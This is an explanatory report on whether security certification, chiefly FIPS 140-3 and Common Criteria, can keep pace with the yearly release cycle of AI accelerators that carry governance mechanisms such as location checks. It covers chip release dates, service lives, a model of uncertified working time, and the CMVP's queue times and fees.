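# Security certification times and the yearly release cycle of AI accelerators

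## What security certification checks, and why it is proposed for AI chips

Security certification checks a product's protections against published requirements. An accredited laboratory examines one named version of the product and writes a report. If an official body accepts the report, it issues a certificate. Governments rely on these certificates when they buy equipment for sensitive work. Some proposals for governing AI would apply the same procedure to AI accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. These chips would have governance mechanisms, which are features that help enforce or verify a rule about AI computing, such as by proving a chip's location. Certification is meant to give governments a reason to trust that proof when they act on it.

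The chipmaker's own word is a weak reason to trust a chip's security. In *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering* (2008), Ross Anderson wrote that outside evaluation is needed because one party often pays for protection while another bears the risk of its failure. In the case of AI chips, a chipmaker would pay to build a location check but would lose little directly if a smuggler defeated it. The loss would fall on the government whose export controls the check was meant to enforce.

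A certificate covers only the exact hardware and firmware (the low-level software that runs a device's controllers) that the laboratory examined. *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (808bits, 2026), a blog post, lists what typically falls outside this boundary: the application that uses the certified part, the policy for managing keys, and the people who operate the equipment. Even inside the boundary, a certificate does not prove that a device is safe. The post describes a certified YubiKey, a small hardware key for logging in, that was weaker than the consumer model. The certificate also applies to only one configuration, which the operator may switch off. The post repeats a sales engineer's unverified claim that over 90% of customers who buy one vendor's certified key-storage devices do so. The operator's ability to switch off the certified configuration matters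 for chip governance, where the operator may be the party that the rule restrains.

### Common Criteria and FIPS 140-3

Proposals for certifying chips usually have one of two schemes in mind.

| | Common Criteria | FIPS 140-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | International standard, ISO/IEC 15408 | US and Canadian standard |
| Who runs it | National certification bodies, with licensed laboratories | The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), with accredited laboratories |
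| What the laboratory examines | The security claims made for the product | The part that performs cryptography |
| Levels | 1 to 7, for depth of examination | 1 to 4, for strictness of the requirements |
| Life of a certificate | Five years as a rule | Five years as a rule |
| Who requires it | Buyers for US national security systems, among others | US federal agencies that protect data with cryptography |

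Common Criteria can cover almost any security function, because the developer first writes a security target, a document stating what the product protects and against which threats. A laboratory then checks the product against it. The developers of two certified products may therefore have promised quite different things. To make products comparable, governments and industry groups write protection profiles, which set reusable security requirements for one class of product, such as firewalls. Anderson noted that evaluation firms can assess a new profile as well as test a product against an existing one. A government could thus commission a profile for accelerators with a location check, and laboratories could evaluate chips against it.

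An evaluation assurance level (EAL) measures how thoroughly the laboratory examined a product, so a product with modest security claims can earn a high level. At EAL1 the laboratory mostly tests whether the product behaves as its documents describe. At EAL4 it also reviews the design and some of the implementation, and at EAL7 the developer must supply a mathematical verification of the design. Anderson observed that the high levels are confined to small, simple products, such as line encryption devices and smartcard operating systems, because they require formal methods. A whole accelerator is too large and complex to fit that description, though a small security block inside one might fit it.

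FIPS 140-3 is narrower and sets requirements for cryptographic modules, the hardware, software or firmware that encrypts data, makes digital signatures and protects keys. The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), run jointly by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, certifies modules against the standard. A laboratory tests the module and sends its documents to the CMVP with a signed recommendation. According to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, CMVP reviewers then return comments, the laboratory answers them (with further testing if necessary), and the module receives a certificate number after a final review.

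The four levels differ most visibly in physical protection. According to SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, they range from basic software-only modules at Level 1 to fully hardened modules at Level 4. From Level 2 upwards, a hardware module needs some defence against tampering. Level 3 is usually required for the keys of certificate authorities, the organisations that verify identities online. Level 4 modules must also withstand environmental attacks, such as abnormal voltage or temperature.

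US federal agencies effectively have to use validated cryptography, because NIST treats unvalidated cryptography as no protection at all, as if the data were plain text. A certificate normally moves to a "historical" list after five years, which is a warning about its age, not a revocation. All remaining certificates under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to that list on 21 September 2026 (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). A chipmaker that wants to sell validated cryptography to the US government now has to plan for FIPS 140-3.

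Cryptography is only one part of a governance mechanism, so FIPS 140-3 could not by itself certify a location check. In one such check, a server at a known place sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply after a delay *t* means the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A delay of 10 milliseconds gives a limit of about 1,500 kilometres. A FIPS certificate could cover the signature method and the storage of the key, but not the server's position, the distance calculation, or whether the key is in the chip that the government wants to find. Similarly, for a usage meter, which would count the computation a chip performs, a certificate could cover the signature on the meter's report but not the count.

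Under NIST's rules, the maker of a product that contains a validated module may advertise "FIPS 140-3 Inside" but may not call the product itself validated. The module's validation also gives no assurance that the product uses the module correctly. The word "compliant" is weaker still, since it means only that the vendor believes the product meets the standard. A rule requiring "FIPS-compliant" accelerators would therefore not require any independent testing.

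### The security parts of an accelerator

Modern accelerators already contain much of what a governance mechanism would need. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes these parts in two of Nvidia's chip architectures. The paper is a vendor's account of a design and includes no independent test results.

The root of trust is the small part of a chip that checks firmware and holds the keys that the chip's other security functions rely on. On Nvidia's GPUs, it sits on the chip itself and uses a key fused into the silicon to establish the chip's identity. Secure boot builds on the root of trust. When the GPU starts, it loads only firmware that carries a valid digital signature from Nvidia, and the hardware then blocks any change to that firmware until the next reset. If a location check were part of the firmware, the chip's owner could not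 remove it by editing the firmware, because the altered version would fail the signature test.

Attestation lets a remote party check a chip's identity, its firmware and how its operator has configured it. The chip produces a signed report of these details, which the remote party can compare with the values it expects. This may be the most useful feature for governance, since a regulator could learn which firmware a chip is running without visiting the data centre.

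Confidential computing protects data while a chip is working on it, even from the company that runs the machine. The customer's program runs in a virtual machine that the processor isolates from its host. The GPU's driver runs inside that virtual machine and sets up a shared secret key with the GPU's firmware, and the two then encrypt and authenticate everything they exchange. The customer's GPU programs can start only after attestation succeeds. When several GPUs work together, the traffic between them is encrypted on Blackwell but not on Hopper, so a laboratory's finding about one architecture would not be enough to judge the other. In full confidential mode the GPU also disables its performance counters, because someone reading them could infer what the chip is doing. A usage meter that relied on similar counters would raise the same concern.

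The list of threats that Nertney and Mandakolathur set for the confidential mode includes software attacks and basic physical ones, such as a probe on the connection between processor and GPU, but excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This exclusion is a bigger problem for governance. It is sensible for a cloud customer who distrusts the host, but a smuggler has the chip in hand and can spend months attacking it. Unless the certification requirements were wider than Nvidia's list, a laboratory could confirm every protection that Nvidia describes without testing the attack that an export-control agency fears most.

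### The proposals, and the timing problem

Researchers have proposed governance mechanisms that go well beyond the features of today's chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) proposes building on chips' existing security functions to enforce export controls and later AI rules, an approach often called hardware-enabled mechanisms. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) proposes an auditable processor that would monitor an accelerator's operation inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Rival governments would be unlikely to accept either mechanism on the manufacturer's word, which is why they would need certification. The more immediate motive for such mechanisms is smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and reports growing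 interest among US policymakers in location checks.

That interest has produced the *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Representative Bill Huizenga and seven colleagues introduced in May 2025. According to the advocacy group American Compass, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42–0 on 26 March 2026. As of 5 December 2026 it is not law. In November, Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) described it as under negotiation for the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a slate of chip bills on 3 December. The version in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have the Commerce Secretary require a "chip security mechanism" on exported data-centre AI chips, to show whether anyone has illegally diverted them.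 On-site audits could count as a mechanism, and the amendment is not to be read as mandating location checks that need physical changes to hardware. It is therefore looser than American Compass's description of the bill as requiring location verification technology. The amendment names no certification scheme, and CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) did not include chip testing in the extra government work it expected from the committee's version. Any certification requirement would have to come from the regulations that the Secretary writes.

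Any such regulation would face a timing problem, because the largest accelerator makers now release a new product about every year, while certification has often taken one to several years and each certificate applies only to an exact version. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) gives a recent example from software. Version 3.5 of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, came out in April 2025, and its cryptographic module received a FIPS certificate in November 2026, about 19 months later. An accelerator on that timetable would receive its certificate after its successor had gone on sale. Huizenga's amendment would give the Commerce Secretary less time than that, one year from enactment, to impose the basic requirement. If a rule allowed only certified chips to be exported, a 19-month delay would keep the newest ones off the export market for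 much of their commercial life. If it let chips ship first and be certified later, thousands could be in foreign data centres before a laboratory finished its evaluation.

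## Setting the date a certificate must meet

The question of whether certification can keep pace with AI chips has at least three meanings, and each sets a different deadline.

The strictest deadline for the certificate is before the maker ships the product in volume. A rule allowing only certified chips to be exported would need this. A looser deadline is any time while the product is still on sale, which could suit a government buyer who can wait a year and then order certified chips. The loosest requires only that the product be certified for most of its working life, even if nobody could buy a certified unit on launch day. A government that wants reliable reports from data centres already in operation might accept this.

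The certification lag, *L*, is the time from a product's first volume shipment to its certificate. The strictest deadline is the first volume shipment itself, which requires *L* to be zero or negative. The other two deadlines depend on how long the maker sells the product and how long each chip works after installation.

### Release dates

A certificate's delay has to be measured from volume shipment, because a chip can be announced years before it ships. Nvidia first showed its Rubin GPU in June 2024, according to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026), and began shipping it in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. A certificate issued on the first day of shipment would look two years late if measured from the announcement, even though no customer would have received an uncertified chip.

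The release dates below run to 5 December 2026, and later ones are the makers' plans.

| Product | Generation or refresh | First shown | First volume shipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper | Generation | March 2022 | Late 2022 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Generation | March 2024 | Around the start of 2025 |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | Refresh | June 2024 | Mid-2025 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Generation | June 2024 | August to October 2026 |
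| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | Refresh | June 2024 | Planned for 2027 |
| Nvidia Feynman | Generation | March 2025 | Planned for 2028 |
| AMD MI350 series | Generation | June 2024 | Mid-2025 |
| AMD MI455X | Generation | June 2024 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Google Trillium | Generation | May 2024 | December 2024 (open to cloud customers) |
| Google Ironwood | Generation | April 2025 | November 2025 (open to cloud customers) |
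| Amazon Trainium2 | Generation | November 2023 | December 2024 (open to cloud customers) |
| Amazon Trainium3 | Generation | December 2024 | December 2025 (open to cloud customers) |
| Huawei Ascend 950, 960 and 970 | One new chip series a year | September 2025 | 2026, 2027 and 2028 in Huawei's plan |

Google and Amazon mostly install their chips in their own data centres and rent out access to them. The nearest equivalent to a first shipment is therefore the date when cloud customers could start using the chip, though the company itself may have started using it earlier.

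A generation brings a new chip architecture, while a refresh improves a product on the same architecture. Nvidia aims for a new architecture every couple of years and an updated product every year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026). Its releases have been less regular. Blackwell came about two years after Hopper, Blackwell Ultra roughly six months after Blackwell, and Rubin a little over a year after that.

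A refresh can still change a lot of hardware. The Next Platform describes Rubin Ultra as "just a doubling up of GPU chips" inside the Rubin socket, from two to four. Memory also grows from 288 gigabytes to a terabyte, and the planned rack holds 144 packages instead of the current 72. A certificate for Rubin would therefore not automatically extend to Rubin Ultra, even if the two shared the same security circuits. Makers also add variants between refreshes. In November 2026, AMD added the MI450X, which has less memory, to the family that includes the MI455X (Peddie, 2026, *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*). A planner therefore has to count separately sold versions, which outnumber architectures.

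### What shipped in 2026

Nvidia shipped Rubin on schedule. In March 2026 it planned to ship in volume in the second half of the year, and on 17 November it announced that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that combines 72 Rubin GPUs with Nvidia's Vera processors, had shipped. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, reports that these racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, and notes that Nvidia gave no unit count.

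Revenue gives a rough idea of how much equipment would ship before a late certificate arrived. In August Nvidia expected to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in the quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported that it met that figure. A certificate issued even three months after first shipment would have come too late for $20 billion of equipment.

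AMD also met its dates. *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported in July that AMD's Helios racks would ship within months. AMD shipped the MI455X, the chip in those racks, in volume during the third quarter. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had brought their first racks online by early November, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026).

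Some announced products slip or disappear. Nvidia unveiled the Rubin CPX, a processor for very long AI inputs, in September 2025 and expected to deliver it at the end of 2026. By March 2026 it was no longer on the roadmap, although The Next Platform said it might be too early to rule it out. If Nvidia had started certification on the day it unveiled the CPX, it could have paid a laboratory for months of work on a product with no shipping date.

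Nvidia's release plan looks firm for the next two years. As of November 2026, the company still intended to release Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026).

### How long a product sells

Under a yearly release cycle, a product can keep selling for more than a year. In Rubin's first quarter, about 81% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue came from other products, including Blackwell chips and networking equipment. Nvidia also still ships some Hopper parts about four years after Hopper's launch, according to Duprey (2026) in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*.

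None of these companies publishes monthly unit sales for each chip, so any sales period is an estimate. Two years is a reasonable estimate for the bulk of a product's sales, since Nvidia releases a new architecture roughly every two years. One year would suit a refresh that its successor quickly replaces, and four would suit a product that, like Hopper, keeps getting orders long after launch.

### How long each chip works

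Cloud companies' accounts give a first estimate of service life, because a company spreads the cost of a server over the years it expects to use it. Amazon used a life of five to six years in its accounts for 2025. It had raised the figure from five years to six at the start of 2024, then cut it back to five for some equipment a year later. Amazon attributed the cut to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, in a filing quoted in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. It also decided to retire some equipment early, which added $920 million in depreciation in the last quarter of 2024, according to the newsletter Deep Quarry. Microsoft and Alphabet use four to six years for certain classes of server, Duprey reports. These figures cover servers in general, and an AI accelerator might have a longer or shorter life than the average server.

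Critics say such depreciation periods are too long. The investor Michael Burry argues that Nvidia's product cycle of 12 to 18 months shortens the real economic life of each generation, and estimates that the industry could understate its depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that even if old chips still work, the accounting may be wrong and the investment may not have earned enough.

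The accounting hardly matters for certification, however, because a chip that has lost most of its resale value can still train or run a model, and a regulator would still want to trust its reports. Burry's argument would imply a shorter service life only if falling values led operators to switch their chips off, and he does not claim that old GPUs become useless.

Evidence from actual use suggests that AI accelerators last longer than the accounts indicate. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) reports that cloud companies withdrew three older Nvidia GPUs, the K80, V100 and P100, after about seven, eight and nine years respectively, and that none was withdrawn because the chips had stopped working. He also traces the common claim that GPUs last one to three years under heavy use to a single 2024 post quoting an unnamed Alphabet architect. Alphabet's head of infrastructure has since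 said that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs run at full utilisation.

Failure rates also seem to be low. Staff at a US supercomputing centre replaced six cards in total while running 448 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days. That is 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s per year. The higher figure of 9% from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model measures interruptions to the job, and a restart fixes most GPU memory errors.

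Operators therefore usually retire a chip because of cost. They have a reason to keep it running while it earns more than its power and space cost. Zeoli puts that running cost at about $0.40 an hour for an A100, which still rented for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour six years after its launch. Part of that margin may come from the present shortage of computing power, and Duprey warns that the arrival of Vera Rubin could weaken demand for older chips.

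The seven to nine years run from a product's launch to its withdrawal, so a card bought two years after launch was in service for two years less. Even so, five years is a cautious estimate of an accelerator's service life, at the low end of Amazon's range and below what the retirement dates suggest.

### What a late certificate costs

A simple model turns these estimates into a deadline. Suppose that a product sells at a constant rate for *T* years, each unit works for *S* years after it is sold, and the certificate arrives *L* years after the first shipment, where *L* is no greater than either *T* or *S*.

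The share of units bought before the certificate is *L*/*T*. A unit sold on the first day works uncertified for *L* years, and one sold just before the certificate arrives works uncertified for almost no time. The early units therefore spend an average of *L*/2 years uncertified. Across all units, early and late, the average is (*L*/*T*) × (*L*/2), or *L*²/(2*T*) years. Dividing by the service life gives the uncertified share of all working time:

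*L*²/(2*TS*)

If a chip is sold for two years and each unit is used for five, a certification lag of one year means half the units are sold before the certificate arrives, but 95% of the total working time is still certified. With a lag of two years, all the units are sold before the certificate arrives, but 80% of the working time is still certified.

If the lag is longer than the sales period but no longer than the service life, all units start out uncertified and the formula becomes (*L* − *T*/2)/*S*. The uncertified share reaches half when *L* equals (*S* + *T*)/2, which is three and a half years here. That is the longest lag that satisfies the loosest meaning of keeping pace, if "most" means more than half. To have 90% of the working time certified, a regulator would need the certificate within about 17 months. The OpenSSL module that took about 19 months would narrowly have missed that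 target, with about 13% of working time uncertified and 79% of units sold before the certificate arrived.

The estimates of *T* and *S* are uncertain, so it helps to see how much they matter.

| Years on sale (*T*) | Service life (*S*) | One-year lag: units sold before certificate | One-year lag: working time uncertified | Two-year lag: units sold before certificate | Two-year lag: working time uncertified |
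|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 5% | 100% | 20% |
| 2 | 3 | 50% | 8% | 100% | 33% |
| 2 | 7 | 50% | 4% | 100% | 14% |
| 1 | 5 | 100% | 10% | 100% | 30% |
| 4 | 5 | 25% | 2.5% | 50% | 10% |

Even if chips last only three years, as pessimists suggest, a two-year lag leaves two thirds of their working time certified. The share of units sold before certification is much more sensitive and depends entirely on the sales period. A buyer or export agency should therefore study sales forecasts closely, while a regulator of installed chips can use a rougher estimate.

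### Assumptions behind the figures

The most important assumption is that units already sold match the version that the laboratory certifies. The model treats a chip installed in January as certified from the day the certificate arrives, but this is true only if the chip has the same hardware as the certified version and the operator installs the certified firmware. If the laboratory finds a flaw during evaluation and the maker fixes it in firmware, operators can update the chips they own, but if the fix needs new silicon, the units sold before it never become certified.

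In that worst case, the uncertified share of working time equals the share of units sold early, so it is 50% instead of 5% after a one-year lag, and 100% instead of 20% after a two-year lag. Even if only one early unit in ten can never match, the uncertified share is 9.5% after a one-year lag and 28% after a two-year lag. A rule that relies on late certification should therefore require the maker to keep the security hardware unchanged from the first shipment, or to record which units differ.

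Sales are not spread evenly over time. If a maker sells most units soon after launch, more of them will predate the certificate than the model predicts, and if sales build slowly, fewer will. The assumption that chips start work on the day of sale is safer. Kerravala reports that the largest cloud companies brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time the previous platform took.

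The percentages also describe a product's whole life. On any single day, a growing fleet will have a larger uncertified share, because more of its chips are new. Zeoli calculates that if the number of installed cards grows by 50% a year, 61% of them are at most two years old, compared with 33% in a fleet of constant size. At that growth rate, a one-year lag leaves about 10% of working chips uncertified on a given day, and a two-year lag about 36%. These figures assume that every product has the same lag and that each year's sales are spread evenly over the products then on the market.

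An hour of work early in a chip's life may also matter more than a later one. Developers train their most advanced models mainly on new hardware, while older chips can do smaller jobs economically. Rental income is also higher early on. By Zeoli's estimate, an H100 bought in late 2023 earns about half of its six-year cash in the first two years. If every unit earned money this way, a two-year lag would mean that about 29% of earnings came from uncertified work, compared with 17% of hours over the same six-year life. A regulator worried mainly about the training of frontier models should therefore set an earlier deadline than one based on hours alone.

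Finally, the model assumes that a certificate never expires. In the main example, the last chips go out of service seven years after launch, but a five-year certificate issued at the end of the first year would expire six years after launch. Unless the maker renewed it, another 5% of the chips' working time would fall after it expired.

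## Estimating the time and cost of a FIPS 140-3 validation

The length of a FIPS 140-3 validation depends heavily on how long the laboratory's report spends at the CMVP, and that time has changed a great deal. The reports for two chip modules that joined the CMVP's list in mid-2025 spent about a year at the CMVP, but by late November 2026 a reasonable estimate for a new submission was four to eight months. Adding two to four months of laboratory testing gives six to twelve months for a simple software module, not counting preparation. A hardware module inside an accelerator would probably take longer, because the laboratory may also have to test its physical defences.

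### From preparation to certificate

The names in brackets below are the statuses on NIST's public list of modules under review, taken from NIST's *Modules In Process*.

| Step | What happens | Who controls the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The maker decides what the module includes, freezes its design and writes the documents | Maker |
| Algorithm and entropy tests | The laboratory tests the cryptographic algorithms and the source of random numbers, and NIST certifies both | Maker, laboratory and NIST |
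| Laboratory testing | The laboratory checks the module against the standard, and the maker corrects any faults | Laboratory and maker |
| Submission and fee (Cost Recovery) | The laboratory sends its report, and NIST collects the fee | Laboratory and NIST's billing office |
| Quality check (Pending Resubmission) | The CMVP looks for obvious problems, and the laboratory corrects them | Mostly the laboratory |
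| Waiting (Pending Review) | The report waits until reviewers are free | CMVP |
| Review (Review) | Reviewers read the report and write comments | CMVP |
| Comment rounds (Comment Resolution) | The laboratory answers the comments, and the CMVP checks the answers | Laboratory and CMVP in turn |
| Certificate (Finalization) | Both make a last check, and the CMVP issues a certificate number | CMVP and laboratory |

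The maker's choices during preparation affect every later step. *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (Lawlor, 2025), a presentation from the testing laboratory Lightship Security, advises makers to draw the smallest boundary they can use, since a larger one earns no extra credit. In an accelerator, that could mean certifying the root of trust or an encryption engine and not the thousands of computing cores. Lawlor also advises involving the laboratory early in product development and freezing the code before testing starts.

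Once the laboratory has a contract and the documents, the maker can have the module put on the Implementation Under Test list. An entry there is weak evidence of progress because, according to NIST's *IUT list*, listing is a marketing service for vendors, and the CMVP does not know when any module's test report will arrive. A rule that let chips ship once they were on this list would require little more than a signed contract and the documents.

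The entropy test can hold up a module that is otherwise ready. Entropy is the unpredictability of the random numbers a module uses to make its keys, and the source of those numbers needs its own NIST certificate. According to Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026), the developers of a cryptographic module for the Go programming language had finished all the algorithm and functional tests by February 2026 but could not submit the report because NIST had sent back comments on the entropy source. The laboratory had apparently not asked them for data that NIST's newer test procedures might require. Lawlor recommends starting the algorithm and entropy work first because of the risk of such delays.

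Lawlor estimates that testing a Level 1 module takes two to four months. Hardware at Levels 2 to 4 also needs physical tests, such as attempts to get past its tamper seals, so the maker has to ship samples to the laboratory or host the testers. Lawlor gives no duration for this extra work. If the module fails a requirement, the maker must fix it and send it back, which takes far longer if the fault is in the silicon than if it is in the firmware.

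NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* (2025) gives the rules for the later steps. NIST has since archived this edition, so a planner should check the details against the current one. The CMVP begins its review only after NIST has received the fee. A laboratory can save time by requesting the invoice before it submits the report, but it then has 90 days to submit the report and can no longer change the security level.

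The CMVP reviews new modules and updates that change less than 30% of a module's security features in a single queue, in order of arrival. While a report is waiting, the laboratory may replace it with an improved version and keep its place. The laboratory must not submit a placeholder, meaning a report on a version that the maker never intended to certify. An accelerator maker therefore could not reserve a place with this year's chip and substitute next year's when a reviewer became free.

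A laboratory or maker that is slow during the comment rounds can delay a module longer than the queue would. Under the 2025 manual, the CMVP puts a module on hold if the laboratory has not answered within 90 days and drops it after 180, unless the laboratory justifies the delay. It may also drop a module that has not finished within two years of the start of its review. These limits seem flexible in practice. On 24 November 2026, 50 modules on NIST's list were waiting for laboratories to answer comments. Twelve had been waiting for more than 90 days, one of them since January.

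### Fees and laboratory costs

NIST publishes its fees and last changed the main ones in January 2025. These apply in 2026:

| Fee | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a new module | $16,000 | $17,000 | $17,500 | $19,000 |
| Extra review, if needed | $3,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |

A new entropy source costs another $5,500, plus $1,500 if it needs extra review. The Canadian side of the programme charges nothing. NIST's fee for reviewing a Level 2 module has risen 70% since October 2021, when it was $10,000.

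NIST charges for extra review when a report is poor or needs too many rounds of comments. It can also charge when a module uses a new technology or is unusually complex, even if the report is good. The first security module from a new kind of accelerator might well qualify, so its maker should budget for the fee.

Laboratories set their own prices, and NIST's *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* (2016) refers makers to the individual laboratories for pricing. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, an analysis of companies that make key-storage hardware, estimates that a FIPS 140-3 certification costs $200,000 or more, including NIST's fees, the laboratory and consultants. Preparing for and passing the algorithm tests can add $100,000 or more. NIST's basic fees for a Level 2 module with a new entropy source are $22,500, less than a tenth of the combined $300,000.

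The total also depends on how many modules a maker certifies. Qualcomm, which designs chips for phones, had seven entries on NIST's list in November 2026, including encryption engines and random number generators. An accelerator maker that certified each security block separately would pay a fee for each one, though it might be able to reuse some of the preparation across blocks.

Even several such validations would cost a large accelerator maker very little. Nvidia's $20 billion of Vera Rubin sales in one quarter is about $150,000 a minute, so $300,000 is about two minutes of sales. A delay that kept the product off the market would cost far more than the validation. The fees might matter more to a start-up that sells a few thousand chips.

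### How the queue built up

The long delays began with the change of standard. Laboratories could test modules against FIPS 140-3 from September 2020 and had to use it for new modules a year later. The CMVP issued its first four FIPS 140-3 certificates, all for Apple software, in December 2022, as the testing laboratory atsec reported in *The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) issues the first FIPS 140-3 certificates* (2022). By late February 2024 it had validated only 19 modules under the new standard, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*.

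On 21 February 2024, the CMVP announced that it would issue interim certificates, after a lighter review, for modules that laboratories had submitted before the start of that year. These certificates lasted two years instead of five, and atsec's *Final call to submit for interim validation* (2024) said they offered reduced assurance because of "decreased rigor" in the review. Each one carried an "Interim Validation" label. A maker could later submit a fuller report, and if the CMVP accepted it, the CMVP removed the label and extended the certificate by three years, according to *FIPS 140 validation* by HCAI, a Californian health agency. A rule that relied on FIPS certificates could exclude the interim ones by referring to the label.

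The laboratories disagreed about how much this helped. In late 2024 atsec called the queue "much improved", and by the ICMC 2025 conference the CMVP had processed more than 147 interim validations (atsec, *Highlights from ICMC 2025*, 2025). But in October 2025 Lawlor wrote that the scheme had not significantly shortened the process, and put the queue time at 13 to 15 months. On 24 September 2025, the Modules in Process list contained 236 modules, and the CMVP had issued only seven certificates in August and September.

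NIST was also losing staff. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reports that the agency had shed more than 700 positions since early 2025. Its Information Technology Laboratory, which includes NIST's part of the CMVP, lost about 89 people and had 289 left. Lawlor estimated that the whole CMVP, including its Canadian staff, had about 15 people.

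CyberScoop reports that the programme's manager, David Hawes, gave two figures for validation times in *Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) Status and Future Plans*, a talk on 21 January 2026. He said that the last 30 validations had taken an average of 348 days, and that the backlog had fallen to about six months, from nearly two years in 2020. It would have fallen further, he said, without the staff losses. The average is higher because those 30 modules had joined the queue many months earlier, when it was longer, whereas six months is the wait a new arrival could expect.

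### Two chip modules that waited

Records from sec-certs, a project that archives NIST's list almost daily, show waiting time and review time separately for two modules. Intel's module is part of a network product, and sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* tracks it from 7 June 2025 to 14 May 2026. Amazon's module is a security engine on the Nitro cards in its cloud servers, and sec-certs tracked it from 24 May 2025 to 5 June 2026.

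| Stage | Intel network module | AWS Nitro module |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for review | 250 days | 329 days |
| Review by the CMVP | 50 days | 25 days |
| Laboratory answering comments | 40 days | 9 days |
| CMVP checking the answers | 1 day | 14 days |
| Total before finalization | 341 days | 377 days |

Intel's module spent at least 73% of its time on the list waiting for reviewers, and Amazon's spent at least 87%. The shares may be higher because the archive has gaps, and either module may have joined the list before it first appears there. The remaining steps took 91 days for Intel and 48 for Amazon. If reviewers had been available immediately, both modules could have completed the process in about three months or less.

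The same process can take three months or a year depending on the queue, though two cases are too few to show what is typical. Once the reviews started, most of the difference in time between the two modules came from how long the laboratories took to answer the comments, which was 40 days for Intel's and nine for Amazon's.

### The fall in 2026

The number of modules on the list rose in the first half of 2026 and then dropped sharply.

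| Date | Modules in Process | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2025 | 236 | |
| February 2026 | 281 | +45 |
| Late June 2026 | 295 | +14 |
| Late July 2026 | 244 | −51 |
| 24 November 2026 | 182 | −62 |

The wait for a reviewer shrank even more than the total. NIST named 174 of the 182 modules on the November list, and only 12 of those were waiting for review. Eight of the 12 had waited less than a month. The other four, all storage drives from SK hynix, had been waiting since 2025, and NIST does not explain why.

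Most of the remaining modules were further along. The CMVP was reviewing 72, half of which had been at that stage for about a month or less, and all for less than four months. Laboratories were answering comments on 50 and correcting early problems in another 15, so laboratories had to act next on more than a third of the named modules. The CMVP was checking answers on 20. The last five were awaiting payment or a final check.

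The review stage may include some waiting. The CMVP began reviewing an earlier version of the Go module on 4 December 2025, and by 21 February 2026 neither the developers nor their laboratory had received any comments. The laboratory told the developers that this was not unusual.

NIST does not explain the fall on its list or in its description of the process, but the numbers give some clues. The CMVP issued about 44 certificates a month between 30 November 2025 and 28 July 2026, as its certificate numbers rose from 5098 to 5445, compared with seven in the two months that Lawlor counted. The list still grew until June, so laboratories must have been submitting modules even faster, at roughly 48 a month between February and June if the CMVP dropped none.

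The end of FIPS 140-2 in September 2026 probably contributed to that surge, because makers with certificates under the old standard had a strong reason to submit replacements in time. Fewer new modules may have arrived after that rush. If the CMVP continued to issue 44 certificates a month after July, the later fall in the total would mean that only about 28 new modules arrived each month. Alternatively, the CMVP may have worked even faster.

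The higher output most likely comes from a change in the reviews. Lawlor reported that on 1 October 2025 the CMVP told laboratories about a plan for quicker, "focused" reviews of some modules, such as Level 1 software. The plan aimed for a six-month queue by the end of 2025 and no queue by mid-2026. Hawes's figure of six months in January matches the first target, and the November list comes close to the second, though a few months late. This is good circumstantial evidence that the CMVP carried out the plan, although Lawlor's account of it is second-hand.

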